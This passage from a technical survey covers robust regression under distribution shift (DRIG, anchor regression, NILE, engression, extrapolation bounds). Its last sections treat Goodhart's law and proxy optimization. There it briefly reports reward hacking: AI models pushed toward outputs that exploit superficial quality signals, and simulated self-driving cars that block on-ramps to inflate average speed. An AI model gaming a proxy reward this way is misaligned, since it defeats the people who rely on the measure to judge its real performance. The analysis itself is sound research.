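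DRIG still can't protect against shifts in a direction in which neither the averages nor the variances changed. Its protection also depends on why a variance changed. In the blood-substance example, suppose X₂ varies more in one hospital because clinicians there give different amounts of a drug that raises it. If the substance has no effect on Y, X₂ predicts Y less well in that hospital, and DRIG reduces its weight. But if X₂ varies more because the patients' underlying illness varies more, the two models of the outcome still produce identical data. The weight then stays at 1, and a drug that raises X₂ could still cause large errors.

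If one hospital measures a predictor badly, DRIG also gives that predictor less weight, whereas anchor regression doesn't adjust for the noise. Noise in the outcome doesn't affect the choice of weights, because it raises the risk by the same amount whatever the weights are.

### When no environment is the calmest

The theorem requires a reference environment with the smallest noise in the matrix sense, meaning that no combination of variables has a larger average square there than elsewhere. An analyst can check this using the predictors and the outcome. The condition fails if, for example, one hospital has more varied doses and the other has more varied patients. Which hospital has the lower risk then depends on b. Shen and colleagues give a weaker condition, which only requires the environments to divide into a group with small shifts and a group with sufficiently larger ones.

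The method of Berarducci and colleagues needs no reference environment. It first finds the weight b* at which a small change in b affects the risk equally in both environments. With one predictor, b* is the difference between the environments in the average of XY, divided by the difference in the average of X². In the example of varied doses, it is 2/2 = 1, the causal coefficient. The penalty grows with the squared distance between b and b*. With several predictors, the average squares may rise from one environment to the other in some directions and fall in others, and the method uses the absolute size of each change.

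This makes the penalty convex, but the set can exclude one of the two training environments. At b*, the penalty is zero, so no distribution in the set has a risk above the training average. Suppose the hospital with varied doses also has a less accurate laboratory, which adds 3 to the variance of Y. At b = 1, the risks are 5 and 8 and their average is 6.5, so the hospital with a risk of 8 is outside the set for every γ. DRIG's set includes it once γ reaches 2.

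Berarducci and colleagues also simulate a case in which shifts act on the outcome Y and on both predictors. The causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but in the limit their method gives 0.44 and −0.92. It relies mostly on the second predictor, which is an effect of Y, because the shift in Y also affects that predictor.

An earlier line of work led to a worst-case version of DRIG. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, showed that making a predictor's risk more stable gives guarantees outside the training sample, at the cost of a higher training risk. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, then allowed for several shifted environments and for shifts in the outcome. Their worst-case risk simplifies to

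R₀(b) + γ (maxₑ R_e(b) − R₀(b)).

This method replaces the average difference in risk in DRIG with the largest difference. Unlike the average, the maximum doesn't dilute a large shift that occurs in only one of ten hospitals. With γ = 1, the method minimizes the largest risk across the training environments, which is known in machine learning as group DRO. Group DRO alone has no parameter for guarding against shifts larger than those in training.

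Kennerberg and Wit also let the effects in B vary randomly between observations, so a treatment may work better in some patients than in others. The distribution of these effects must be the same in every environment, and the limit on the size of a new shift must hold for each value of B. They prove that the best predictor is unique except in special cases and that one can estimate it consistently, although calculating it exactly requires solving high-degree polynomials.

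They also show that one can rewrite any finite collection of nonlinear environments in this form, apart from degenerate cases. But the rewriting constructs artificial shifts and noise to fit the environments already seen. Tripling an artificial shift may not describe what happens when the real shift triples, so the result doesn't give a general guarantee for nonlinear systems.

### Adapting to a new environment

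A new hospital may have plenty of data on its patients but few recorded outcomes. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting heart rate 48 hours after admission to intensive care, where the predictors are available immediately but the outcomes are known only two days later.

*DRIG-A* gives each training environment its own penalty weight. It chooses the weights so that the combined averages of squares and products match those in the new hospital as closely as possible. It can do this without any outcomes. When there are far fewer environments than variables, even the best combination may match poorly.

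*DRIG-A+* replaces γ with a matrix that rescales and mixes the predictors in the penalty, plus a single factor for the outcome. It sets the matrix using data from patients without outcomes, so it needs the scarce outcomes only to set the factor. Shen and colleagues prove that this again minimizes the worst-case risk over a set of shifts, and that the set's shape and size depend on the matrix. The set also depends on the unknown effects in B, so the analyst can't say exactly which shifts it contains.

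Another theorem compares DRIG-A+ with least squares fitted to the new hospital's own data. DRIG-A+ has lower expected risk when there are enough patients without known outcomes and few enough with them, provided that the products of X and Y vary enough from patient to patient. The theorem does not quantify this advantage. DRIG-A+ generally does not recover the causal coefficient, even when DRIG with a very large γ would.

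Matching the predictors cannot resolve the blood-substance example, where the new hospital's predictors have the same distribution under both models.

### Ordered and censored outcomes

Squared error doesn't suit every outcome. If a study ends while some patients are still alive, their survival times are *censored*, meaning that researchers know only a lower limit. Severity grades from 1 to 5 have an order, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends anchor regression to such outcomes.

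They use *transformation models*, which predict the whole distribution of the outcome instead of just its average. The analyst picks a simple distribution F, such as the normal, and the model learns a function h that never decreases in y:

P(Y ≤ y given X = x) = F(h(y, x)).

Fitting maximizes the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data. For a censored patient, this is the probability of surviving at least as long as the patient was observed.

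The anchor penalty also needs some equivalent of the error Y − bX. Kook and colleagues use the *score residual*, which is the rate at which an observation's log-likelihood would change if one added a constant to the model. Some cases make this more concrete:

- For a fully observed outcome in a normal linear model, the score residual is the ordinary error divided by its standard deviation.
- For a yes-or-no outcome in a logistic model, it is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.
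- Suppose a patient is still alive when observation stops, exactly at the median survival time that the model predicts for them. If F is normal, the score residual is about 0.80. This is the average amount, on the transformed scale, by which patients who outlive their predicted median exceed it.

The new objective is the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on the part of the score residuals that the anchors explain. As the penalty grows, the anchors and the residuals become uncorrelated. Kook and colleagues prove results on when the residuals are invariant across anchor values and when valid instruments identify the causal parameter. They don't show that the training objective equals a worst-case risk, as it does in the original anchor regression, so the evidence for robustness under limited shifts comes from their simulations and one application.

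### Why the linear proof doesn't carry over

Bühlmann proposes a nonlinear version in which Y depends on X through an arbitrary function f, while the anchors and hidden variables still have linear effects. The objective stays the same except that f(X) replaces bX, so almost any machine-learning method can be used to fit f. He warns that the algorithm may work poorly if the relation is too nonlinear.

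Changing the objective is easy, but the proof relied on the error being a weighted sum of the noise and the shift. Consider again the two hospitals with average doses of +1 and −1, and suppose the true equation is

Y = X + (X² − 3) + 2H + ε₃.

The average of X² is 3 in both hospitals, so the predictor X has an average error of zero in each, and its anchor penalty is zero. If the linear theorem applied, its risk would be the same under every shift in X. But in a hospital with an average dose of √5, which γ = 5 is supposed to cover, the average error is 4, and this alone adds 16 to the risk. At an average dose of 4, the average error is 15.

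A more flexible model could learn the squared term from the training data, but the penalty wouldn't help it do so. The penalty compares average errors at the doses seen in training, and in a nonlinear model these don't determine the errors at other doses. The shifts that nonlinear anchor regression protects against therefore have no simple description.

### Trees and neural networks

*Anchor boosting*, introduced in its current form by Londschien and colleagues, uses the anchor objective with gradient-boosted decision trees, which are commonly used for hospital data. It first predicts the overall average for everyone, then adds many small trees, each correcting the remaining errors.

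In ordinary boosting with squared error, each tree is trained to predict the patients' current errors. In anchor boosting, the tree's target is the patient's error plus (γ − 1) times the average error in that patient's hospital. If a patient's error is 1, the hospital's average error is 0.5 and γ is 5, the target is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The tree divides the patients into groups, and each group needs a correction. The corrections depend on one another because patients from one hospital usually end up in several groups, and every correction changes the hospital's average error. Anchor boosting therefore solves for all the corrections jointly. For squared error, this gives the exact minimum of the objective for that tree. The algorithm then adds only a fraction of each correction, typically a tenth, before fitting the next tree.

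Bühlmann's earlier version of anchor boosting lacked the joint step, which Londschien and colleagues found important when γ is large, especially for yes-or-no outcomes. For those outcomes they use score residuals, with a probit model instead of a logistic one because only the probit version keeps the objective convex. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations takes under about a minute on a machine with 32 cores.

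Londschien and colleagues say that anchor boosting has no guarantee for shifts of limited size. The only theory they cite is a preliminary result by Bühlmann about risk staying constant when γ is infinite. They rely on the intuition from the linear case that equalizing errors across environments makes a predictor more robust, and on the fact that trees predict a constant outside the training range. Constant predictions bound the error from bad extrapolation, but they also prevent the trees from following a trend that continues beyond that range.

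Neural networks can use the same objective, but they usually learn from small random batches. A batch may contain only a few patients from each hospital, so each hospital's average error in that batch is largely due to chance. The earlier formula for small environments also applies to batches. With 32 observations per environment in each batch, a γ of 10 acts like a γ of about 7.8, and with only two observations it acts like 1.8, however much data there is overall.

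To deal with this, Londschien draws a fixed number of observations from every environment and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance. For a network trained on taxi trips from 261 pickup zones, this meant batches of 8,352 trips. Keeping running averages across batches is an alternative, but they become outdated as the network changes. Londschien proves the guarantee only for the linear method and says nonlinear models need a separate analysis.

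### Anchors as a way to create training data

*Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) uses the altered data from anchor regression to give neural networks more training examples. The method doesn't need environment labels, because an algorithm groups similar observations into clusters and the cluster labels serve as the anchors.

Anchor regression moves the averages of different environments apart. Schneider and colleagues then divide the result by √γ, which leaves each cluster's average where it was. The new version of an observation x in a cluster with average c is

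c + (x − c)/√γ,

and the outcome changes in the same way. With γ = 4 the point moves halfway towards the centre of its cluster, and with γ = 1/4 it moves twice as far away. For every batch, the method draws γ at random between 1/α and α, where the analyst chooses α.

Moving points along straight lines distorts a curved relation, but only slightly if the clusters are small. In Schneider and colleagues' example of 30 points on a cosine curve, the new points lie closer to the curve with 12 clusters than with five.

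For a linear model, one can calculate how much robustness this adds. Fitting a line to the new points at a fixed γ gives exactly the anchor regression solution with clusters as anchors. But the method uses values of γ both above and below 1, and their effects largely cancel. Apart from the effects of using batches, setting α to 2 is equivalent to anchor regression with a γ of only about 1.08, and setting it to 10 is equivalent to a γ of about 2.2.

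The clusters also fail the theorem's condition that nothing else in the model causes an anchor, since the observations determine which cluster they belong to. Anchor data augmentation is therefore better understood as a way to reduce overfitting than as protection against a known set of shifts. In benchmarks, it did as well as or better than other augmentation methods, including C-Mixup, which blends pairs of examples with similar outcomes, though the gain was marginal on some datasets.

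### Which nonlinear models have a guarantee

A linear method can handle curved relations if it is applied to nonlinear features of the data, such as X and X². Shi and Xu (2022), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery via Kernel Anchor Regression*, do this with kernels, which allow a very large or infinite set of features without computing each one. Their method predicts the features of X and the outcome Y from the anchors, rescales both as in linear anchor regression, and regresses the rescaled Y on the rescaled features. One version uses separate parts of the data for the three regressions. They prove that the estimates converge and give conditions for identifying the nonlinear model.

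The guarantee against shifts doesn't necessarily carry over to a model that is linear in features of X, such as X². If a new policy adds t to the dose X, X² goes up by 2tX + t². This change is larger for patients who already had a high dose, who tend to be sicker. The shift in X² therefore violates the linear theorem's requirement that the shift be independent of the noise.

Sola and colleagues assume that some features don't have this problem. In their model, the predictors are nonlinear functions of a smaller number of hidden quantities. These quantities and Y follow a linear causal model, and shifts add to them. For instance, dozens of monitor readings might reflect a few aspects of a patient's condition, and hospitals might differ by additive shifts in those aspects.

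The method first uses a neural network to compress the predictors into a few features, from which a second network must be able to reproduce the distribution of the original data. A further penalty pushes the features towards a normal distribution within each environment. The method then applies DRIG to the features. The features may differ from the hidden quantities by an invertible linear transformation and a constant, because the weights in DRIG can compensate for the difference.

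Sola and colleagues prove that, given such features, the DRIG objective equals the worst-case risk over DRIG's usual set of shifts, now applied to the hidden quantities and Y. If the noise and shifts also have elliptical distributions, such as the normal, and a shift changes the average of Y only through the hidden quantities, no other predictor, linear or not, has a lower worst-case risk. They describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for shifts of limited size in nonlinear models.

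Finding the right features is the difficult part. Existing proofs that this is possible make assumptions about the function that produces the predictors from the hidden quantities, for example that it is piecewise linear or polynomial. That function must also stay the same in the new environment. It might change if a hospital replaces its monitors, even if the patients are no different.

In simulations with two hidden quantities and ten predictors, the method had lower errors under shift than ordinary training or invariant risk minimization. It also did well when the test data violated its assumption of elliptical distributions. Invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training. Sola and colleagues think this may be because it guards against shifts of any size, while the test shifts were limited. The simulations used data generated from the model the method assumes, so they do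 not test what happens if no suitable features exist.

The 2026 theorem of Berarducci and colleagues also applies to nonlinear predictors that are weighted sums of functions the analyst chooses in advance. The robustness set then limits the average squares and products of those functions, so it is harder to tell which real changes it contains. Suppose the functions are X and X², and doses in each hospital are normally distributed with variance 2. Raising the average dose from 1 to 10 increases the average of X⁴ from 25 to about 11,200, and γ would have to be large enough for the set to include this increase.

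Neither theorem covers boosted trees or a neural network trained directly on the anchor objective. The proof by Sola and colleagues also benefits from the normal distribution's unlimited range. With infinite data, every combination of the hidden quantities would occur in training, so the network could learn the right features everywhere. A real dataset covers a limited range, and the network's features may be wrong outside it.

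## Going beyond the range of the training data when relations are not linear

The linear theorem extends to larger shifts because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. If relations can curve, a larger shift can make predictions unreliable even in a direction that training covered well, because it moves patients outside the range of the training data.

In the example of two hospitals with different dosing policies, write the outcome as Y = f(X) + 2H + ε₃, and suppose that no patient in training received a dose above 3. Two functions then fit the training data equally well:

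- f₁(x) = x at every dose.
- f₂(x) = x up to a dose of 3, and x − (x − 3)² above it, because of a side effect that begins there.

| Dose | f₁ | f₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | −39 | 49 |

The two functions also have the same slope at 3, so the side effect can't be detected at the edge of the data. If f₁ is true, the causal coefficient of 1 has a risk of 5 at any dose. If f₂ is true and a new hospital gives everyone a dose of 10, the same coefficient has a risk of 2,406. A prediction halfway between the functions would be off by 24.5 at that dose, whichever function is true. Raising γ would not change this.

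### Distribution generalization

When are the training data enough to choose a good predictor in such cases? Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, answer this for a model that keeps the anchor A and the hidden confounder H but allows curves:

- X = g(A) + noise that may depend on H
- Y = f(X) + noise that may depend on H

The *causal function* f replaces the causal coefficient. The analyst states which functions f and g are allowed and which interventions may occur. Several models will usually imply the same training distribution. *Distribution generalization* is possible if, for any margin, however small, there is a single predictor whose worst-case risk in each of those models is within that margin of the lowest achievable in that model.

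The support of X is the range of values it takes in training. An intervention is *support-extending* if it produces values of X outside this range, and *support-reducing* otherwise.

An intervention's effect on the confounding also matters. Giving patients random doses is *confounding-removing*, because X no longer depends on H. Adding 2 to everyone's usual dose is *confounding-preserving*, because H affects X as before. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions *well-behaved* if at least one intervention in it removes confounding or all of them preserve it.

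Without such a restriction, generalization can fail even if everything is linear. Suppose a new hospital sets each dose to a fixed multiple of the severity H. The training data don't determine the scale of H, so the new doses could be any size, and any weight other than the causal coefficient may have an arbitrarily large risk. The causal coefficient is also far from the best choice, because the new doses reveal each patient's severity exactly, and a predictor adjusted to the right scale could use this.

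### Interventions on the predictors

Two conditions decide what is possible when the interventions act on X:

- *Identification*: all models that imply the training distribution have the same f on the support of X. A strong enough instrument can ensure this.
- *Extrapolation*: any two allowed functions f that agree on the support agree everywhere.

For a well-behaved set of interventions on X, Christiansen and colleagues prove three results:

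- If the interventions stay within the support, identification is sufficient for generalization.
- If they extend the support, identification and extrapolation together are sufficient.
- If f may be any continuous function and the new values of X fill some region outside the support, generalization is impossible, even with identification. For every predictor and every number c, some model with the same training distribution gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least c above the best possible.

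The two positive results have similar proofs. If every intervention preserves confounding, the analyst can subtract the known f(X) from Y to get the noise in Y, and use the training data to learn how that noise varies with X. Together with f at the new values of X, this determines the joint distribution of X and Y after each intervention, so the analyst can look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. If some intervention removes confounding, the causal function f has the lowest possible worst-case risk, because its risk is the same under every intervention on X and no predictor does better under the intervention that removes confounding.

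The impossibility proof generalizes the example of f₁ and f₂. For any predictor and any region of new doses that some intervention produces with positive probability, one can construct a second causal function that equals the true one on the support, equals the predictor plus a large constant in the new region, and is continuous in between. The training data look the same under both functions. But if the second function is the causal one, increasing the constant makes the predictor's error in the new region as large as one likes, while predicting with the second function itself would give a risk equal to the variance of the noise in Y.

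Limiting the slope of f gives an intermediate result. If no slope exceeds K and the new doses lie within a distance δ of the support, two functions that agree on the support differ by at most 2Kδ at those doses. When all the interventions remove confounding, any allowed function that equals f on the support therefore has a worst-case risk within 4K²δ² of the best possible. In the dosing example, with K = 1 and δ = 2, this is an increase of at most 16 over a risk of 5.

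### Interventions on the anchor

An intervention on the anchor changes X only through g. Christiansen and colleagues therefore add the condition that the training data determine g at every value the anchor takes, in training or afterwards. Each intervention on the anchor then amounts to a confounding-preserving intervention on X. Generalization is possible if identification holds and either X stays within its support or the extrapolation condition also holds. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because linear anchor regression handles shifts of limited strength without identifying f.

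A linear f is not enough if g may be any continuous function. Suppose hidden confounding makes the noise in X and Y correlated, and the interventions set the anchor to fixed values in a bounded set, part of which forms a region outside the anchor's support. Generalization is then impossible. The proof has one argument against the causal function and another against every other linear predictor:

- At each fixed anchor value, moving the weights slightly away from the causal coefficients, in the direction of the confounding, lowers the risk. Because the set is bounded, one small step works for all its values, so the causal function is never the best choice.
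- For any other weights, there is a g that matches the training data but takes a huge value at some new anchor value. X is then huge as well, and the risk grows without limit.

In the dosing example, suppose the anchor is a hospital's budget, which was −1 or 1 in training, and a new hospital has a budget of 3. If this raises the average dose to 3, anchor regression with γ = 5 has a risk of 4.76. If it raises the average dose to 30, the risk is 77.5, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient. The anchor regression theorem still holds, because it applies to shifts in X up to a certain size, whatever budget produces them.

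If the anchor is a hospital label, every new hospital has a label that never occurred in training, and its shift may extend the support of X. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that methods such as anchor regression can't be expected to work in nonlinear models without strong restrictions on g.

### Continuing in a straight line

The simplest way to satisfy the extrapolation condition is to assume that f continues in a straight line outside the support, with the slope it has at the edge. Christiansen and colleagues use this assumption in their method NILE (nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator).

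Inside the range of the data, NILE fits a smooth curve made of 50 basis functions. It uses the anchor as an instrument and applies 50 nonlinear functions to it, to get as many instruments as coefficients. It then minimizes the anchor regression objective plus a penalty on curvature. Like PULSE, NILE raises the anchor penalty only until a statistical test no longer rejects the fitted curve.

If f is linear outside the range of the training data and the anchor functions identify f within that range, NILE's worst-case risk approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. This holds for sets of interventions that keep the variance of X bounded and include one that removes confounding.

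The experiments used samples of 200 observations and 100 functions per setting. Without confounding, NILE gave nearly the same results as ordinary regression extended in a straight line beyond the data. With confounding, NILE had a lower worst-case risk than ordinary regression under strong interventions. An established nonparametric instrumental-variable method was slightly better than NILE within the range of the data but worse beyond it. In a separate comparison within that range only, NILE estimated the causal function more accurately than several other nonlinear methods.

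However, all the functions in the extrapolation experiments became linear before the edge of the training range and stayed linear beyond it. The results show that NILE can exploit the assumption of linearity outside the range, but not how often that assumption holds. If f₂ is the true function in the dosing example, NILE would continue with a slope of about 1 and be wrong by about 49 at a dose of 10. Even if the assumption is correct, an error of 0.1 in the slope at the edge becomes an error of 0.7 at that dose. NILE also becomes slow with more than a few predictors.

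### Noise that enters before the curve

Most regression models add noise to the outcome, as in Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider adding it to the predictor instead:

Y = g(X + η).

For example, patients may absorb more or less of a drug than the recorded dose. A patient with a recorded dose of 3 who absorbs 2 units more than usual responds as if the dose were 5. The training data then contain information about g at 5, even though no recorded dose exceeded 3.

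Extracting this information requires the whole distribution of outcomes, because a method that fits only the average outcome discards it. Suppose the median of η is zero and g is increasing. If the 90th percentile of the outcome at a dose of 1 equals the median outcome at a dose of 3, the 90th percentile of η must be 2. The 90th percentile of the outcome at a dose of 3 is therefore g(5).

Engression trains a neural network to turn a dose and random noise into simulated outcomes. The training loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same dose. With the first term alone, the network would predict the median every time, so the second term is subtracted to make it reproduce the spread of the real outcomes.

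Shen and Meinshausen prove that if g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and η is unbounded, the training data determine the distribution of Y at every value of X. Under the same conditions on g, if the noise is instead added to g(X), two models that agree on the training range can differ by any amount outside it. If η never exceeds η_max, engression recovers a nonlinear g only up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest X in training. A larger η_max therefore allows extrapolation further beyond the training range.

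Engression can thus extrapolate only as far as the doses that patients actually absorbed. If absorbed doses in training went up to 5, a side effect that begins at 6 would not appear in the data. The method also assumes that the distribution of Y given X stays the same, which is false in the dosing example, where a new policy changes how dose relates to severity.

In a case that Shen and Meinshausen work out, the true curve is quadratic, X takes only two values in training, and noise is added to the curve's output. Engression then converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those two values. That line is wrong unless the quadratic term is zero, but fitting a quadratic curve by ordinary regression would have no unique solution.

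They also tested engression on real data from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. For 59 prediction tasks with a single predictor, they split the data at five points along the predictor's range and trained on either side, which gave 590 comparisons. The table shows how often each method's squared error outside the training range was well above that of the best method in the same comparison, with neural networks tuned by cross-validation:

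| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Neural network, absolute error | 44% | 9% |
| Linear least squares | 54% | 11% |
| Neural network, squared error | 56% | 25% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

All but one pair of variables appeared in both directions, and the noise assumption can't hold fully in both. Engression therefore seems useful even when its assumption is only roughly right. Linear models often came second. Shen and Meinshausen think this may be because the relations were nearly linear outside the training range.

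### Linear effects on a hidden state

Because g is unknown, an intervention that sets the anchor to a new value could cause a shift of any size. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) removes this problem by assuming that actions linearly affect a hidden state, which the analyst observes only through other variables. In reinforcement learning, for example, the hidden state might be a robot's true position, the observed variables its camera images, and the outcome its reward. If the method can recover the hidden state up to an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant), the effect of an untried action on that state can be inferred from the effects of actions already tried.

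This assumption determines how far the state moves, but only partly determines what happens to the outcome there. If raising a control by one unit moves the state by 2, raising it by five units moves the state by 10. If other causes already moved the state that far in training, we can use the data to estimate how the outcome responds. Otherwise, we need a separate assumption to extrapolate how the outcome depends on the state. Much as in the 2025 method of Sola and colleagues, linearity has to hold for variables nobody observes, and their relation to the observed variables must not change.

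### Slopes no more extreme than those in training

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, calculate a range of possible continuations instead of choosing one. They assume that the derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside it, in any direction. With first derivatives, this means that the slope of f outside the support stays between its lowest and highest values inside it. These limits come from the data, unlike the constant K above.

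Suppose the slope of f varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, and f(3) = 3. At a dose of 5, f must lie between 4 and 6, and at a dose of 10, between 6.5 and 13.5. The midpoint has the lowest worst-case squared error, so the best prediction at a dose of 10 is 10, which is off by at most 3.5. The general bounds use Taylor's theorem, which limits how far a function can move from a known point given its derivatives. They are as narrow as the assumption allows, and on the support they equal f, so predictions there don't change.

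Pfister and Bühlmann also define an *extrapolation score*, the width of this range divided by the standard deviation of the errors in training. If that standard deviation is 2, the score is 1 at a dose of 5 and 3.5 at a dose of 10. They advise caution when the score is above 1, because the uncertainty from extrapolation may then exceed the ordinary noise. The score depends on which variables affect f. If f depends only on the dose, a patient of unusual age but ordinary dose gets a score of zero.

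The assumption is most harmful when the training data look simplest. In the example of f₁ and f₂, the slope is exactly 1 throughout the training data, so the upper and lower bounds coincide. At a dose of 10, both equal 10. The score is zero, even though the prediction would be wrong by 49 if f₂ were the true function.

### What training data can test

Training data can contradict some of these assumptions, but they can't confirm what any of them implies beyond the observed range. The functions f₁ and f₂ imply the same training distribution, yet a straight continuation and the limit on slopes both hold for f₁ and fail for f₂, so no test on those data can show whether the assumptions are true.

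Analysts can run a partial check by holding out the edge of the observed range, for example by fitting a model on doses up to 2 and testing it on doses from 2 to 3. Shen and Meinshausen's comparison on real data works this way. The check can expose a method that extrapolates badly over short distances, but both functions would pass because they are straight up to 3.

Engression's assumption that noise enters before the curve also has consequences within the support. Outcomes should vary more at doses where the curve is steep, and a model's failure to reproduce this pattern would count against the assumption. If g is linear, noise before and after the curve produces the same distributions, so the data can't distinguish the two. Even a perfect fit doesn't determine g beyond x_max + η_max. More broadly, Jakobsen (2021) argues in *Causality and Generalizability* that inferring causal effects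 from observational data always requires some unfalsifiable assumptions.

A trial at higher doses could distinguish f₁ from f₂, but one that raised the dose only slightly would need many patients. If every participant receives the same dose, the difference between the functions reaches twice its standard error with about 320 patients at a dose of 3.5, or 20 at a dose of 4. At a dose of 5, two patients are enough, but the side effect lowers their outcomes by 4.

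## Proxies that part from the target only under larger shifts: the formal argument

The examples so far concerned whether a predictor still works in whatever conditions a new hospital happens to have. A proxy often has to work in harder conditions, because people who use it to make decisions also try to raise it. If a health service pays hospitals according to a score, the hospitals will look for ways to increase it, and may end up in conditions that never occurred when researchers compared the score with patients' health. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to make such decisions.

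### Extremal failures and selection on noise

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from its target, which Garrabrant first set out in 2017. Two of them require no cheating or intervention in the system, because selecting cases with high proxy values is enough.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, and the target and noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Cases with a proxy value of 4 then have an average target of 2. The proxy overstates the target in these cases, but a higher proxy value still means a higher target on average.

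In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting high proxy values moves the system into states where the earlier relation between proxy and target no longer holds. The target may then fall as the proxy rises. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms:

- *Model insufficiency*: the relation is the same everywhere, but the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only in the observed range. Suppose the target is x − x³/100 and the proxy is x. They differ by only 0.01 at x = 1, but at x = 10 the target is 0.
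- *Change of regime*: the relation itself is different beyond some point. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. A rule that is perfectly correct below that boundary can fail above it.

A proxy that simplifies the target usually makes small errors on the training data, which an anchor penalty might detect, but a proxy that departs from the target only after a change of regime may make no such errors.

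### A small difference in training

Suppose T is how ill a patient really is, and a hospital has two measurements of it:

- P = T + D is a score computed from patient records. D depends on how thoroughly staff write down symptoms.
- Q = T + e is a brief examination, where e is noise with variance 1.

D is 0.1 in one training hospital and −0.1 in the other. Assume that T varies so much between patients that the weights on P and Q must add up to 1. Anchor regression then gives P a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01γ). Later, hospitals start to earn more for sicker patients, so staff record every symptom they can find, and D rises to 5.

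| γ | Weight on P | Squared error in training | Squared error at D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A γ of 2,500 covers shifts 50 times as large as those in training, which matches the increase from 0.1 to 5. Small training shifts can therefore be enough to protect against very large ones. The drawback is that the predictor almost stops using a score that was nearly perfect in training.

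It also takes a lot of data. If the recorded values of T contain noise with variance 1, about 200 patients per hospital are enough to detect that P's average error differs between the two hospitals. But with samples of that size, a γ of 2,500 acts like one of about 185, which covers values of D only up to about 1.4. With 20,000 patients per hospital, the same γ acts like one of about 2,200.

The calculation also assumes that the difference between proxy and target grows in proportion to the shift. In the example of x − x³/100, if x is close to 1 in one hospital and close to −1 in the other, the proxy is off by about 0.01 in each. A linear model implies an error of 0.1 at x = 10, but the actual error is 10.

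### No difference in training

Now suppose that staff in both hospitals document symptoms in the same way, so that D is always 0 and P gets a weight of 1 at any γ. If D later rises to 5, the squared error is 25. No method can detect this problem from the training data, as with any shift in an unseen direction. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because its robustness set contains no shifts in D.

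A threshold is more misleading, because training did include shifts in the relevant direction. Suppose a hospital uses the dose x of a drug as a proxy for the benefit to the patient. The benefit equals x up to a dose of 2, but beyond that, side effects reduce it to 4 − x. The two training hospitals have different average doses, but neither gives any patient more than 2.

| Dose (x) | Proxy | Target | Squared error |
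|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | 36 |

The proxy has no error for any patient in training. The anchor penalty is therefore zero at every γ, as are the penalties of DRIG and CVaR anchor regression, which also depend on training errors. Anchor regression gives x a weight of 1 at every γ, so the proxy is anchor stable, and the projectability condition also holds. Yet the squared error beyond the threshold is 4(x − 2)², whereas under the theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues on anchor-stable coefficients, the risk would stay the same for shifts in x of any size.

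The theorem does not apply here because it assumes linearity, which holds at every dose in the training data but not at a dose of 2. Knowing the causal effect at the training doses would not help either, because one more unit of the drug does add one unit of benefit at each of them.

### When an optimizer chooses the shift

An optimizer that maximizes the proxy will always choose the highest dose allowed. The table also shows that patients benefit most if that limit is 2, get no benefit if it is 4, and are worse off than with no drug if it is above 4.

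The regression theorems only partly describe this process. They cover the worst shift in the robustness set, so the guarantee holds even if someone deliberately picks a damaging shift from that set and applies it to everyone. But they also require the shift to be independent of the noise. An optimizer usually violates this requirement, because it can select individual cases in which the proxy happens to be too high.

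Suppose again that the proxy equals the target plus independent noise, where the target and the noise are both normal with variance 1. If an outside change raises every target by the same amount, the proxy's average squared error is still 1. If an optimizer instead picks the case with the highest proxy value out of 100, the proxy is 3.5 on average, the target is 1.8, and the average squared error is 3.7.

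The proxy also influences how far the optimizer moves and in which direction. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes AI models towards outputs that were rare in their evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. Past variation between environments is therefore a poor guide to how large a shift an optimizer will cause.

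A low average error in training doesn't rule this out. Suppose one training patient in 1,000 did receive a dose of 3. The proxy's average squared error is then only 0.004, but an optimizer that can choose any dose up to 3 will give that dose to everyone. More generally, an error of size d in a fraction p of cases adds pd² to the average squared error, so rarer cases can have larger errors without raising the average much, and an optimizer can make those cases common.

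### Staying close to known behaviour

Guarantees for optimization therefore limit how far the optimizer may move. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *reward* is the number that the policy is trained to maximize. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have correlation r in the situations that arise under this policy. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speed goes with short journey times as long as the cars drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other cars waiting.

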